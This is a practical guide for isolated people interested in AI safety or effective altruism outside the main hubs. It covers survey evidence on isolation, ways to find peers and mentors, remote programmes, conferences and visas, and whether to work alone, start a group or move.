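# Being the only AI safety or effective altruism person in your country or region

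## How common isolation is, and how to check whether you are alone

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and act on them, mostly through their donations and careers. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The two overlap because AI risk has long been one of EA's main causes, though plenty of AI safety researchers have no interest in the movement. The people and organisations in both are concentrated in a few hubs, such as London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Elsewhere, people usually make contact through a local group, such as a university club, city meetup or national association, run by a paid or unpaid organiser.

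People who call themselves isolated can mean different things. Some know of nobody else in their country, or nobody within a day's travel. Others have a handful of people nearby who share the interest and meet now and then. Some belong to a group that looks healthy from outside but would stop within weeks if its one organiser left. People with nobody nearby hardly appear in the evidence, nearly all of which comes from people with at least a handful of others around them or from organisers describing their members.

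### Where people are

The best source on where people in EA live is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs about every two years. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. *EA Survey 2024* (Elsey and Moss) gives the share living in each place, and multiplying that share by 2,078 gives roughly the number of respondents there.

| Place | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
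|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 715 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 280 |
| Rest of Europe | 32% | 665 |
| Everywhere else | 20% | 415 |
| All low- and middle-income countries (these overlap with the rows above) | about 7% | 145 |
| Low- and middle-income countries other than Brazil, India, China and the Philippines | about 3.5% | 73 |

London had the most respondents of any city (6.7%), followed by the Bay Area (5.7%), Washington DC (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Together they make up less than a fifth of the sample, and most respondents live outside the major hubs. Living outside a hub is a weak sign of isolation, since it also describes someone in a commuter town an hour from London.

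The bottom rows of the table come closer to measuring isolation. Germany alone had 7.0% of respondents, about as many as all low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) together. Brazil, India, China and the Philippines account for about half of the LMIC share. That leaves about 73 respondents in all the other LMICs, or roughly 60 to 85 allowing for the rounding in "about 7%" and "about half". There are well over a hundred of these countries, so they average less than one respondent each. Elsey and Moss also note that South East Asia, Africa and the Middle East have few respondents or none, as in earlier years.

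The survey is voluntary, so its figures are not a full count. Nobody knows the true size or make-up of the movement, and the researchers suspect that less engaged people answer less often. In a small community, an organiser can get nearly every member to fill in the form, which may partly explain why Estonia, with little more than a million people, supplied 1.9% of respondents. Small countries' results also vary by chance. In the discussion under OscarD's *Number of EAs per capita by country* (2024), Moss explained that a small country can enter or leave the top of the per-capita ranking because it had five respondents one year and none the next. If your country shows zero respondents, there may still be people in the movement there who didn't fill in the form.

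Group counts show a similar pattern. *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023), from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), reports a December 2022 census answered by 309 active groups in 56 countries. CEA, which supports EA groups and runs conferences, knew of about 63 more active groups that did not respond. Of the 309, 76 were in the United States, 13 in all of Africa and five in South America. Six of the African groups and 13 of the 33 in Asia had started in 2022. More than half the world's countries had no group in the census. These figures are four years old, and CEA has since held events in more places. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first EAGx conferences (regional EA events) in Nigeria and São Paulo took place in 2025.

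A country with a group can still have a fragile community. In Rethink Priorities' *EA groups survey 2020*, the median organiser spent 10 hours a month on their group, and the median estimate for all organisers combined was 20 hours. Comparing medians this way is crude, but it suggests that one person often does about half the work. In the 2022 census, 14 groups reported that they were no longer active.

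For AI safety alone, the numbers are smaller. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. Employers are heavily concentrated in hubs, so most countries probably have no more than a few people doing this as a job. Groups are more widespread than jobs, and *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a copy of the directory on AISafety.com, includes groups in Bulgaria, Colombia, Hungary, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

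### What isolation costs

The most direct data on this are old, from the 2019 EA Survey. When 1,756 respondents picked the main barriers to getting more involved, 32% chose a lack of suitable job opportunities, 30% chose having no close friends in EA, and 26% chose EA jobs being too hard to get. Of these respondents, 412 wrote in a barrier of their own. About 6% of those, some 25 people, mentioned geography, saying they saw no way to do more without moving.

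Respondents also estimated how many people in EA they knew well enough to ask for a personal favour. Of the 1,580 who answered, 26% said none, 25% said one or two, and 18% said more than ten. This is probably the most direct measure of isolation available, and it suggests that having few contacts is common even inside the movement. It doesn't show that distance is the cause. Less engaged respondents were much more likely to name a lack of friends or of a local group as a barrier. Lacking company may have made them less engaged, or they may have been less engaged to begin with and never looked for it.

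When asked what keeps them involved, 1,746 respondents could choose up to three factors. Personal contacts were the most common choice at 43%, followed by EA groups at 27% and the blog *Slate Star Codex* at 21%. Someone who lives far from others in the community can still easily read the blog.

Rethink Priorities later dropped the question about favours for lack of space, so no newer figure exists. The closest substitute comes from 2024, when 31% of respondents said none of the listed sources had brought them an interesting and valuable new personal connection in the past year, up from 19% in 2022. The 2024 figure was 55% among less engaged respondents and 13% among highly engaged ones. These figures again include both people who cannot meet anyone and people who don't much want to.

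Organisers outside the main countries say that isolation limits careers. In February 2020 the Local Career Advice Network, a volunteer project to improve career advice outside the US and UK, surveyed 27 group organisers, 11 of whom ran national groups. The volunteers expected to hear about a lack of opportunities and about members who could not move abroad for work. To avoid suggesting those answers, they asked organisers to list their members' bottlenecks before showing them any categories. As they expected, difficulty moving abroad ranked near the top, for reasons that included visas, money and separation from family. So did poor information about high-impact jobs, low motivation and personal uncertainty. Six organisers named a shortage of local EA jobs, and one said their country had no suitable academic supervisors for AI safety.

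No single bottleneck dominated, and the less obvious ones may matter more to a person who is alone. Four organisers attributed their members' uncertainty to low confidence, including the belief that you can't have an effective career unless you fit one of the jobs recommended by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That belief could easily survive where nobody nearby is doing anything different. However, these are organisers' impressions of other people, and the Network suspected that members hide some problems, especially health problems, from the person who runs their group.

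The most detailed look at AI safety comes from Australia and New Zealand. In 2024 a local field-builder (someone who brings people into a field and connects them) interviewed 35 people for about an hour each, condensed their complaints into 15 barriers, and then surveyed 37 people, 17 who already worked in AI safety and 20 who hoped to. Respondents scored each barrier from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

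| Barrier | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paying AI safety jobs | 3.11 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 |
| Confusion about how much upskilling is needed | 2.72 |
| Lack of good local training programmes | 2.49 |
| Lack of strong local, in-person networks | 2.33 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.06 |

At least in this group, employers and mentors were harder to find than companionship. People in governance and policy felt the lack of jobs most (3.46), while technical people most felt the lack of a mentor (3.30). This is mildly encouraging for technical people, because video calls can replace a local mentor but not a local job.

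The survey also asked how often people had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career. Of the 36 who answered, 2 said always, 12 often, 12 sometimes, 7 rarely and 3 never. The headline figure of two thirds counts only "often" and "sometimes", and including "always" raises it to 26 of 36, or 72%. Thirty of the 36 had at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure.

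The survey can't show how much of that is due to living in Australia or New Zealand, because it had no comparison group. Job-seekers in London or Berkeley might report as much self-doubt. People who were struggling may also have been more likely to respond. And the respondents were not alone in their countries, since the AISafety.com directory lists groups in Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. If loneliness is this common where groups exist, it may be worse where there are none, but that is a guess.

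Some evidence conflicts with this. Elsey and Moss found that satisfaction with the EA community, on a scale of 1 to 10, averaged 6.9 in the US and 7.0 in the UK, the two countries with the most people, and 7.4 in the rest of Europe. They think time in the community explains part of the gap, since satisfaction falls the longer people have been involved, and Americans and Britons have been involved longest. Even so, these figures don't suggest that people outside the US and UK are less satisfied. But the comparison mostly covers countries like Germany and the Netherlands, which have well over a hundred respondents each, so people there have many peers in their own country.

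The bigger problem is that people who gave up because they had nobody to talk to have little reason to fill in a survey for a movement they have left. Roughly three quarters of the people who answered in 2022 could not be matched to a response in 2024. Many surely skipped a survey or changed their email address, but value drift, the gradual loss of a person's commitment to altruistic aims, would look the same in the data.

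Asking people still in EA why others left helps only a little. In a 2019 survey, 421 respondents described somebody they knew who had disengaged, and 25% of them cited a lack of community or interested friends as a reason. But of the respondents who knew nobody in EA well enough to ask a favour, 98% also knew nobody who had left. Few people know when an isolated person leaves, so the 25% may well be too low.

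### How to check whether you are alone

Many people who believe they are alone have not looked very hard, or looked once some years ago. In 2018, 35% of EA Survey respondents knew of no local group near them, but some of them probably lived near one. It is worth spending an evening or two searching to avoid spending a year wrongly assuming you are alone.

You can start with the two directories that 80,000 Hours' *Meet people* recommends: the effective altruism directory for EA groups and the AISafety.com communities page for AI safety groups. The AISafety.com page has an interactive map of more than 100 in-person communities, which Robertson announced in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*. It also helps to look at neighbouring countries and at groups for speakers of your language, such as IA Safety, which connects Spanish speakers worldwide. The directory gives each group an activity level, and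 the copy from March 2026 lists the Melbourne and Canberra groups as only "semi-active". A listing can stay up after a group has stopped running, so it's worth writing to the organiser before relying on it. An empty map is also weak evidence that you are alone, since 63 groups were missing from CEA's census.

You can then search social media for the name of your city, country or university with "effective altruism" or "AI safety", in the local language as well as English. Facebook is still worth trying because many older groups started there and some are still there. Organisers also have their own Facebook group, where you can ask whether anyone knows of people near you.

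Next, you can ask organisations that keep records of people involved. CEA runs online courses, which had 769 graduates in 2025 according to Li and colleagues, and several people have started a group after finishing a virtual programme. Someone in your country may have taken the same course as you last year and also assumed that nobody else there had. CEA may not be able to give you names, but you can offer your own details for it to pass on. For AI safety in Europe, the European Network for AI Safety exists largely to connect people with organisers and events in their area. You can also ask EA Anywhere, an online group for people wherever they live.

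Conference attendee lists include people who belong to no group. According to figures posted under OscarD's article, EA Global in London in 2024 had 675 attendees from the UK, 214 from the US, 95 from Germany and one from Iceland, though others in Iceland may not have attended. If you go to a conference, you can look for people from your country and its neighbours in the list and write to all of them. If you can't travel, you could try a virtual event or ask an attendee to check the list for you.

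The last search takes longest, and people skip it most often. Every country of any size has academics and officials who do related work but have never called it AI safety or effective altruism. Computer scientists may work on robustness, interpretability or formal verification. Officials may be drafting the national AI strategy, sitting on a standards committee or running the cybersecurity agency. On the EA side, relevant people include development economists who run randomised trials, pandemic planners and animal welfare lawyers. The terms vary by country. AI Safety Brazil deliberately covers both AI safety and AI ethics, and in many places searching for "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" will turn up far more people. You can find names in recent papers from your nearest university and in the list of experts your government consulted on AI. After reading the papers, you can write to three or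 four of these people with a specific question about their work, and ask each of them who else in the country you should talk to.

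## Finding peers, mentors and training from a distance

If you find nobody nearby, you still need company, feedback on your work, and proof of ability that a stranger will accept. Online groups mostly provide company, mentors and advising calls provide feedback, and courses and research programmes provide credentials. Some programmes provide more than one of these, but you can find company in a Slack workspace with thousands of members and get no feedback on your draft, or finish a good course and have nobody to talk to a month later.

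### Company

Sami Mubarak came up with the idea for EA Anywhere in 2020, while living in Saudi Arabia with no local group. Mubarak had known about EA for around a year but had no one to discuss it with in person. During the pandemic, two local groups let Mubarak join their video meetings and book clubs, but lockdowns were ending and both groups would soon meet in person again. Mubarak proposed a permanent online replacement, with a call every other Sunday, in *Announcing the EA Virtual Group* (SamiM, 2020).

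A year later, the six-person discussion had grown into several events a week. In their 2021 review, Jurczyk and Mubarak describe weekly meetups that alternated between discussions and socials, coworking sessions, one-on-one calls, a reading group, and separate meetups for Asia-Pacific time zones. At least 93 people from 23 countries had attended a meetup, at least 30 of them more than once. But the organisers estimated that half the attendees already lived near an active local group. Only a quarter, or about 23 people, had neither a local nor a national group. The organisers advertised mostly in places where people already heavily involved in the community would look, and many people who joined the Slack or mailing list never came to an event.

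EA Anywhere's Slack workspace is still running. In 2023 it absorbed a dozen professional workspaces, and weekly active members rose from 210 to 360 within about a month. Berezhnoi, one of the organisers, later put the number above 500. AISafety.com's directory, *Communities*, listed the workspace as "very active" in March 2026, and EA NZ's *Connect with other aspiring EAs, face-to-face* still sent New Zealanders without a local group there in January. It is less clear whether the video meetups continue. The group's EA Forum listing, *Effective Altruism Anywhere*, advertised meetups, reading groups and game nights in April 2025 but showed no upcoming or past events, which may only have been a display fault. Joining the Slack and asking is the best way to find out when the next call is.

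A big Slack workspace may not help much with loneliness by itself. In the discussion under the Australian and New Zealand survey, one commenter described spending about three years in places with little or no EA community. Reading the Forum and Slack gave them some sense of connection, but a video chat about once a month with the same few people probably helped most. They still found online contact much worse than meeting in person, and time zones were a nuisance. This is one person's experience, but a monthly call is easy to try. You can post in a Slack channel that you're looking for three or four people within a few hours of your time zone, and agree on the next date before each call ends.

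A shared language or profession gives such a group something to talk about. Spanish speakers have IA Safety's monthly meetups and a Slack workspace for EA and rationality, Altruismo Eficaz y Racionalidad. French speakers have a Discord server called Sécurité de l'IA. *Communities* lists all three as very active. For people who find it easier to discuss a paper than to introduce themselves, it also lists a fortnightly AI safety reading group and a Discord server for interpretability research, which has its own reading groups and project check-ins.

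Professional groups don't always last. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists Slack workspaces for engineers, philosophers, psychologists, Christians, Jews and others, and several of the older ones are now channels inside EA Anywhere. Friedrich (2025) announced in *Sharing Our Archived Workplace & Professionals Groups Overview* that High Impact Professionals had stopped maintaining its directory of such groups. You may want to check the date of a group's last message before writing a long introduction.

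### Feedback and mentors

Many respondents to the Australian and New Zealand survey lacked a mentor. For people in that position, the hard part is getting someone to agree to a first call.

It's usually a mistake to ask a stranger to be your mentor, because you're asking them to commit an unknown amount of time to someone they can't yet judge. If you instead send a short piece of work with one question about it, they can read and answer it in ten minutes and see how you think. Many researchers also find it hard to resist responding to something they disagree with.

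A good first email is about 150 words long. It says in a sentence who you are and where you live, links to a short, finished piece of your work, and asks a question that this person is unusually well placed to answer. "How do I get into interpretability?" is a poor question, because several websites already answer it. It would be much better to ask, "I reran your probe on Swahili prompts and it failed on much shorter ones than you report. Is that more likely to be tokenisation or a mistake in my third step?" You can offer a 20-minute call at a time that suits their time zone, or a reply by email if they prefer. If the advice is useful, you can act on it, send the result a few weeks later, and ask for a second conversation. After three or four rounds, this person is effectively your mentor.

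The work doesn't have to be original or even good. The AI Crossroads describes how its writer, who left Microsoft and later moved into AI and biosecurity policy, read a lot about AI but made real progress only after starting to talk to people. About a month before an EA Global conference, the writer tried to build a website listing AI safety resources. People at the conference said that others had already done this and that it wasn't very valuable. The writer still thinks the attempt led to better conversations, because it showed a wish to contribute as well as to find a job. This is only one case, and the writer had a doctorate, had worked at McKinsey and lived in Seattle. Strangers may be slower to answer someone without those advantages, who may then need to write more emails. 80,000 Hours has example scripts for cold emails and warns that people won't always reply.

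Current AI models are good at finding bugs and weak arguments, so it makes sense to use one before asking for a researcher's time. They are less useful for learning what a particular team is working on or who might be hiring.

Advising calls are easier to get than mentors, but they serve a different purpose. AI Safety Quest offers 30-minute "navigation calls" with volunteers, who typically aren't experts in AI safety but know the field's programmes and organisations. They can suggest next steps and introduce you to people with similar interests, but you shouldn't expect a technical review. 80,000 Hours takes applications for calls with its advisors, who give career advice and can connect you with people working on AI safety. You will get more from either call with a specific question, such as whether to spend the spring on a particular course or project, than with a broad one about what to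 do with your life.

The most dependable way to get sustained feedback is to join a programme that assigns you a mentor. SPAR, a remote research programme, provides one for three months, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses, offers weekly mentoring in its project course.

### Courses, research programmes and fellowships

The programmes below are remote. All have competitive or limited places, and their dates change from round to round.

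| Programme | Length and weekly hours | Cost or pay | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy (BlueDot Impact) | 25 hours, over 5 days or 5 weeks | Free | Any background |
| Technical AI Safety (BlueDot Impact) | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Free | People who know the basics of how language models are trained |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint (BlueDot Impact) | 30 hours | Free, with grants for computing costs | Graduates of the technical course have priority |
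| Better Futures Fellowship | 9 weeks, at 5 hours rising to 5–10 | Free | People deciding whether to focus on this work |
| SPAR | 3 months, at 5–20 hours | Unpaid in 2025, with computing costs for some projects | Students and professionals with a relevant technical or policy background |

For most people with no contacts, a BlueDot Impact course is the best start. In its *Technical AI Safety* course, each week or each day, groups of about eight do two to three hours of reading and writing and join a two-hour video call with an expert. BlueDot takes participants worldwide and tries to match you to a group in a suitable time zone, which matters a great deal if you live somewhere like Fiji. It also issues certificates that you can share publicly, but your classmates may prove more valuable, since they're the most natural people to ask for a monthly call afterwards.

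BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. It has also trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, of whom "100s", or at most a tenth, now work on making AI go well. Both figures can be true if many trainees never graduate, or if "impactful" covers a lot of jobs. Neither shows how much the course helped, because many participants were already strong candidates when they applied.

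If you don't code, you can do a written project in the Project Sprint, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*. The Better Futures Fellowship combines five weeks of discussion in groups of four to eight with a four-week project that every participant publishes. Its organisers report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of AI safety courses, so at least two in five applicants took part.

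SPAR is harder to get into, but most of its projects end in a paper or preprint with the participants as co-authors. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* pairs each participant with a professional researcher, and many participants start with no research experience. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and took applications from 17 December to 14 January, so anyone interested in spring 2027 may want to check the site now. Participants can work from anywhere, but it's worth asking a prospective mentor when the team holds its calls.

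SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. People who send more applications may also be keener or better qualified. I roughly estimate that each application had about a 9% chance of success for people who sent one or two and about a 5% chance for people who sent more, though their overall chance of a place was still higher. The choice of project matters too, since the most popular one drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Someone with no contacts should probably apply to at least six projects, including a few little-noticed ones.

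Three other remote options take less commitment or need more checking. Apart Research's *About* describes weekend research hackathons, called Sprints, that are open to anyone. More than 8,700 people have taken part, submitting over 1,700 projects, and just over 100 researchers have been through Apart's fellowship. A Sprint is a quick way to produce the short piece of work you need for a cold email. EA Virtual Programs, which CEA runs, are guided group discussions that last several weeks and cater to different levels of knowledge. They are more useful for meeting people and learning the basics of EA than as a credential for a technical job. AI Safety Camp publishes projects that applicants can browse, but it's worth checking its current dates, hours and funding before you plan around it.

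Many of the better-known fellowships require you to travel:

- Isaac O (2026), in *Astra Fellowship 2027*, describes five funded months in Berkeley.
- Kamuri (2026), in *LASR Labs Winter 2027 AI Safety Research Programme*, describes 13 weeks in London with a £15,000 stipend.
- Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal* describes nine funded weeks in London.
- ML4Good ran nine-day camps in Britain and France in autumn 2026, for about 20 people each. Participants paid their own travel, with some help for people in the region who needed it.

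The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also has a three-month fellowship in spring 2027, with a stipend of $18,000 to $24,000 according to *IAPS AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* (Chishti, 2026). It's worth asking whether you can do it from your own country, and asking every programme abroad which visa its participants use before you start an application.

Many winter rounds have already closed. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) recommends filling in expression-of-interest forms in the meantime, since application windows are short and nearly every programme has one of these forms. Rejection is normal. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg reports several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety, and used the time to analyse the projects that four fellowships offer and publish the analysis.

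### Conferences, travel money and visas

A conference, whether in person or online, can supply a year's worth of introductions in a weekend. Berezhnoi met a mentor at EAGxVirtual in 2020, and the two worked together for six months. A later edition drew 600 applications from more than 70 countries before it had announced its full programme. But in October 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* listed no virtual conference among its upcoming events. The next two EA Global conferences are in San Francisco on 19–21 March 2027 and in London on 28–30 May.

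EA Global is for people who already know the ideas well and are acting on them. A standard ticket costs $500, but students and people looking for work can request a free one on the application form. EAGx events are mainly for people from the host region, and most offer free entry. One-day EA Summits are introductions, so they are better for finding beginners near you than for finding a mentor.

Travel is usually the larger cost. EA Global's *Travel Support* is meant for people who earn less than $50,000 a year, with exceptions for people who earn more but couldn't afford to come without it. Staff decide on admission before they can see the request for money, so asking doesn't hurt your chances of getting in. They can't fund everyone, so if you book before hearing back, you may have to pay for the trip yourself.

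Regional events can be stricter. EAGxCDMX, the 2026 conference in Mexico City, capped support at $250 for people elsewhere in Mexico, $400 for Colombia, Venezuela and Central America, $600 for Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia, and $800 for the Southern Cone. It paid for at most two nights' accommodation and covered visa fees only in exceptional cases. Some people received the money in advance, and everyone had to keep receipts. People who can't carry the price of a flight on a card for several weeks can ask about advance payment before they book.

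The Centre for Effective Altruism can send admitted conference attendees a letter for their visa application, but it doesn't advise on the application itself. Admission takes up to about two weeks, and in many countries the wait for a visa appointment is far longer. Anyone who needs a visa for London in May should apply to the conference this month and check the embassy's current wait the same day.

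### What the contact is like

People from outside the West may reasonably wonder how these mostly Western communities will treat them. The best evidence is *Non-Western EAs' perception of cross cultural interactions they had with Western EAs*, which reports half-hour interviews by Yi-Yang, a community member from South East Asia. Yi-Yang approached 43 conference attendees, and the final document covers 21 people, including a few recruited elsewhere. Nineteen found their cross-cultural interactions in EA almost all neutral or positive. Of the 14 who compared these with interactions outside EA, seven thought they were about the same, five better and two worse.

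Yet 17 of those 19 also described at least one bad experience. Ten had met what Yi-Yang calls a subtle act of exclusion by a Western member, which is behaviour that is hard to pin down but unfairly signals that someone doesn't belong. Nine reported other negative experiences, such as struggling to connect or to keep up in English. Four described being excluded by other non-Western people or excluding themselves, for instance by changing their accent. Four of the 21 felt that Westerners had treated people like them in a demeaning way. One felt like a source of local information instead of an equal collaborator. Another was bothered by how the organiser of an AI safety event said that the global south isn't very important for AI safety. Some experiences were kinder. In one discussion, two Westerners noticed that they were dominating and spoke less so that the interviewee could join in.

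Almost all of the interviewees had been to a conference, and at least eight now lived in Northern Europe, so the sample leaves out people who had a bad first call and never came back. Yi-Yang also suspects errors in both directions, because some people are rude to everyone and small slights are easy to forget. For someone joining from a distance, the interviews suggest that most contact will go fine and that an occasional condescending remark is likely. After one unfriendly call, it makes more sense to ask someone else next time than to give up on the whole community.

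### An invented example: three months at six hours a week

Hana, a hypothetical software developer in Addis Ababa, has never met anyone who works on AI safety. She has six hours available each week, or 78 hours over 13 weeks.

In the first three weeks she has 18 hours. She spends three of them joining the EA Anywhere Slack, asking there if anyone wants a monthly call, and booking a call with AI Safety Quest. She spends three more applying for BlueDot's technical course and for EA Global in London, with a request for travel support. She uses the other 12 for a small experiment that few researchers could do as easily. She takes 50 harmful requests that an open-weight model refuses in English and checks whether it also refuses them in Amharic.

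The course takes five hours a week for the next six weeks. She uses the sixth hour for her monthly call and tidying up the experiment, and she asks her facilitator which people work on model safety in languages other than English. The spring SPAR deadline falls during the course. She skips it because six good applications would take most of a month, and plans to apply in the autumn round.

She has 24 hours over the last four weeks. She writes up the experiment in three pages, publishes it, and emails six researchers a different question each. Suppose two reply, and one points out that her translations were more polite than the English originals, which might explain half the effect. She reruns the test with blunter wording and sends back the new numbers. If nobody had replied, she would have asked two classmates to criticise the write-up, fixed the problems they found, and sent it to six more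 people. In week 13 she applies for the Project Sprint, with the rerun as her proposed project.

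## Deciding whether to work alone, start a group or move

People can take courses, work with mentors and do their first projects from home, so most can put off this decision for a year or so. After that, they can carry on alone, start a group or move to a hub. None of these choices has to be permanent. Someone might work alone for a year, spend three months on a fellowship in London, and then go home and start a group.

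| | Working alone | Starting a group | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and temperament | Suits people who finish things without a boss or an audience | Suits people who like hosting and can explain the ideas well | Suits people who learn fastest beside experienced colleagues |
| Money | You can keep your present job | Events are cheap, but most organisers work unpaid | Rent is high, though pay often is too |
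| Family | Little disruption | Costs some evenings and weekends | A partner may need a new job, and parents may be a flight away |
| Visas | Only for conferences and short programmes | Only for conferences and short programmes | Can rule out the whole plan |
| Would someone else do it? | Depends on the project | Probably not, if no group exists | Often yes, since hub employers have many applicants |

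Working alone is underrated for people who don't enjoy organising. *A concrete model for running an EA group*, an older guide, advises some people to build their own skills and knowledge instead of starting a group, depending on how good they would be at community building and how many people nearby might be interested. *One-on-ones*, from CEA's guidance, warns that an uncomfortable first chat can put a newcomer off. If you dread such chats and are good at machine learning, research is probably a better choice for you than organising.

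Even so, it helps to have one colleague. In 2026, a full-time organiser at EA Switzerland argued that finding the first person who shares your interest matters far more than finding any later one, and that most people won't start research on existential risk until they do. This is one organiser's impression, but it suggests that a weekly call with one collaborator could provide much of what people hope to get from a group.

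### What you can do from home

In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* (January 2026), lamparita asked whether a Latin American would have to move to the US to make a big difference, since many influential positions require US citizenship.

Someone who has spent several years advising people outside the US recommends two kinds of work that don't require moving. One is research on the technical questions behind regulation, such as how inspectors could check what a data centre is computing. The other is national policy, even in countries with no leading AI company. Brazil, for example, can't regulate American developers, but it could fund the technical research or be the first country to endorse a treaty against building superintelligence. It could also ban the development of the most advanced models while allowing ordinary uses of AI, which would disrupt little because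 nobody there is building such models. Industry lobbying may be weaker there than in Washington.

The same adviser once ran a wargame in which the EU team proposed a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, and the US and Chinese teams signed it. That is weak evidence, because players give up nothing by signing.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks that trying to influence American AI development through "middle powers" (countries with some influence, but less than the US or China) doesn't really work. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* summarises the reasons: outside pressure will become less effective as AI becomes more politically important, openly trying to constrain the US has already made it reject international governance more forcefully, and advocates lose standing at home when they work against their own country's interests.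 Leicht thinks advocates should instead help their governments adopt AI well, prepare for its harms and avoid strategic blunders. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that most countries outside the US and China will by default get all of the risk from AI and almost none of the benefit.

One commenter from Nigeria objected that this advice assumes a country already has a say in setting the rules, while Nigeria still needs to get one before others set them.

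Leicht is probably right that a single small country has little influence on the main developers. But a treaty needs many signatories, and somebody has to persuade each government. Both sides recommend policy work at home, so their disagreement matters less than it seems for a person choosing where to live. Preparing a country for AI-enabled cyberattacks is useful with or without a treaty, so it's a safer first project than a treaty campaign.

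There may also be more local jobs than you expect. EU law requires each member state to name authorities to enforce the AI Act, and interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026) found that only nine of the 27 had officially done so by early 2026. Poland's new law creates a commission that will investigate problems with AI systems and vet high-risk tools, according to Polskie Radio. Poland also funds research. A researcher at NASK, a state research institute with its own AI safety team, won a national grant of about 1.17 million złoty to study how to evaluate the safety of AI models (NASK, 2026). For jobs like these, knowing the local language and legal system gives you an advantage you would lose in London.

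### What moving gains and costs

The main reasons to move are jobs and colleagues. In the discussion under *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, one person described returning to Melbourne after more than four years in Oxford and London. They suspected that their impact had dropped a lot, even though they still went to a conference or two each year. They missed the deeper connections and chance conversations, and few distant employers would hire them. They thought that living outside a hub but in the same country and time zone would have been much less of a disadvantage. Working remotely with a British team is much easier from Lagos, which is never more than an hour from London time, than from Melbourne, which is nine to eleven hours ahead.

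The post itself argues that people overestimate the benefits of living in a hub, and that cheaper places leave more money and freedom for risky projects. It adds that many of the writer's friends in hubs work from home most days, go to at most two EA events a month and barely talk to anyone in co-working spaces. Both accounts are anecdotal, and both could be true. Living in a hub is most useful to people looking for a first job or changing fields, and much less useful to someone who already has a remote job and a strong network.

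It makes sense to check immigration rules first, including which visa the employer will sponsor, whether it ties you to that employer, and whether your partner could work. If you can't move to the best-known hubs, you may still be able to move to a less famous city. A member of EA Serbia has promoted Belgrade as a hub mainly because people with weaker passports find it hard to get into Budapest, Prague or Lisbon.

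Your country also loses something when you leave. Ajay argues in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* that no Asian middle power can match the salaries the US or China offers AI researchers, so talent leaves. How much your country loses depends on what you would have done if you had stayed. It could lose a lot if you're the only person who understands AI risk and knows the officials writing the country's first AI law, but may lose very little if you're an engineer with no interest in policy or organising.

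Moving can be hard to reverse, often because people never get round to deciding whether to stay. *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home* describes how its writer avoided that decision from 2018 to 2021, partly because it meant weighing their work for farmed chickens against their children's relationship with their grandparents. The writer stayed in London by default until they resolved in 2022 to decide that year. If you move, it's worth setting a date, perhaps two years out, to decide again.

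### Starting a group with one volunteer

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) advises prospective organisers to check for an existing group first and to look for someone to start one with. Organisers also need to know enough to answer newcomers' questions. A member of CEA's groups team once set the minimum at about the level of the *EA Handbook* (CEA's introductory reading) or the book *Doing Good Better*. Organisers should also decide whom the group is for, because students and working professionals like different places and times. CEA has revised its groups guide since some of this guidance appeared, so the best starting point is its *EA Groups Resource Centre 2025* (2025).

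The guidance describes several types of group:

- A city group holds regular meetings for people who live close enough to attend.
- A university group mostly introduces students to the ideas, and may get free rooms and a stall at the clubs fair if it registers.
- A national group supports local groups, translates material and speaks to the media.
- Other groups serve a workplace, a profession, a cause or people who meet online.

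In a city with one main university, a single group for students and non-students can work well if some events are off campus. Except in very small countries, it's usually a mistake for a group to call itself national when all its events are in the capital, because people elsewhere will join the mailing list, find they can't attend anything, and feel left out.

*Your first event* recommends a workshop, short reading or video if more than half the guests will be new to EA, since newcomers at a purely social event may mostly talk to each other and leave with the wrong idea of EA. If most guests already know the ideas, a café or picnic is fine. Low turnout is normal, so you can arrange for a friend to come to make sure you won't be sitting alone.

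Here is one way to spend ten hours a month, the median organiser's time in the 2020 groups survey:

| Monthly activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| One open social in a café, including travel and reminders | 3 |
| Three or four calls with newcomers | 3 |
| Messages, the calendar and the directory listing | 2 |
| A call with an organiser in another country | 1 |
| Reading about a question you couldn't answer | 1 |

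Running a group could take little of your time. *How I organise a growing effective altruism group in a big city* describes how EA London grew while its organiser spent under 30 minutes a month choosing a time and place and posting them online. London has far more potential members than most places, but a monthly evening in a café takes little work anywhere.

Many guides describe much bigger groups. A playbook for new organisers, written by Andy, the lead organiser of EA DC in Washington, at the request of CEA's grants manager, recommends that within two months a group should have a website, automatic welcome emails, introductory calls, a code of conduct, a member database, monthly socials and a prominent talk. Groups with one or two paid staff typically also run introductory courses, career advice, an annual retreat and a newsletter, support volunteers in other cities, and do their own fundraising.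 A full-time job is about 170 hours a month, 17 times what the median organiser had, so a volunteer who tries to do everything on the list will do most of it badly.

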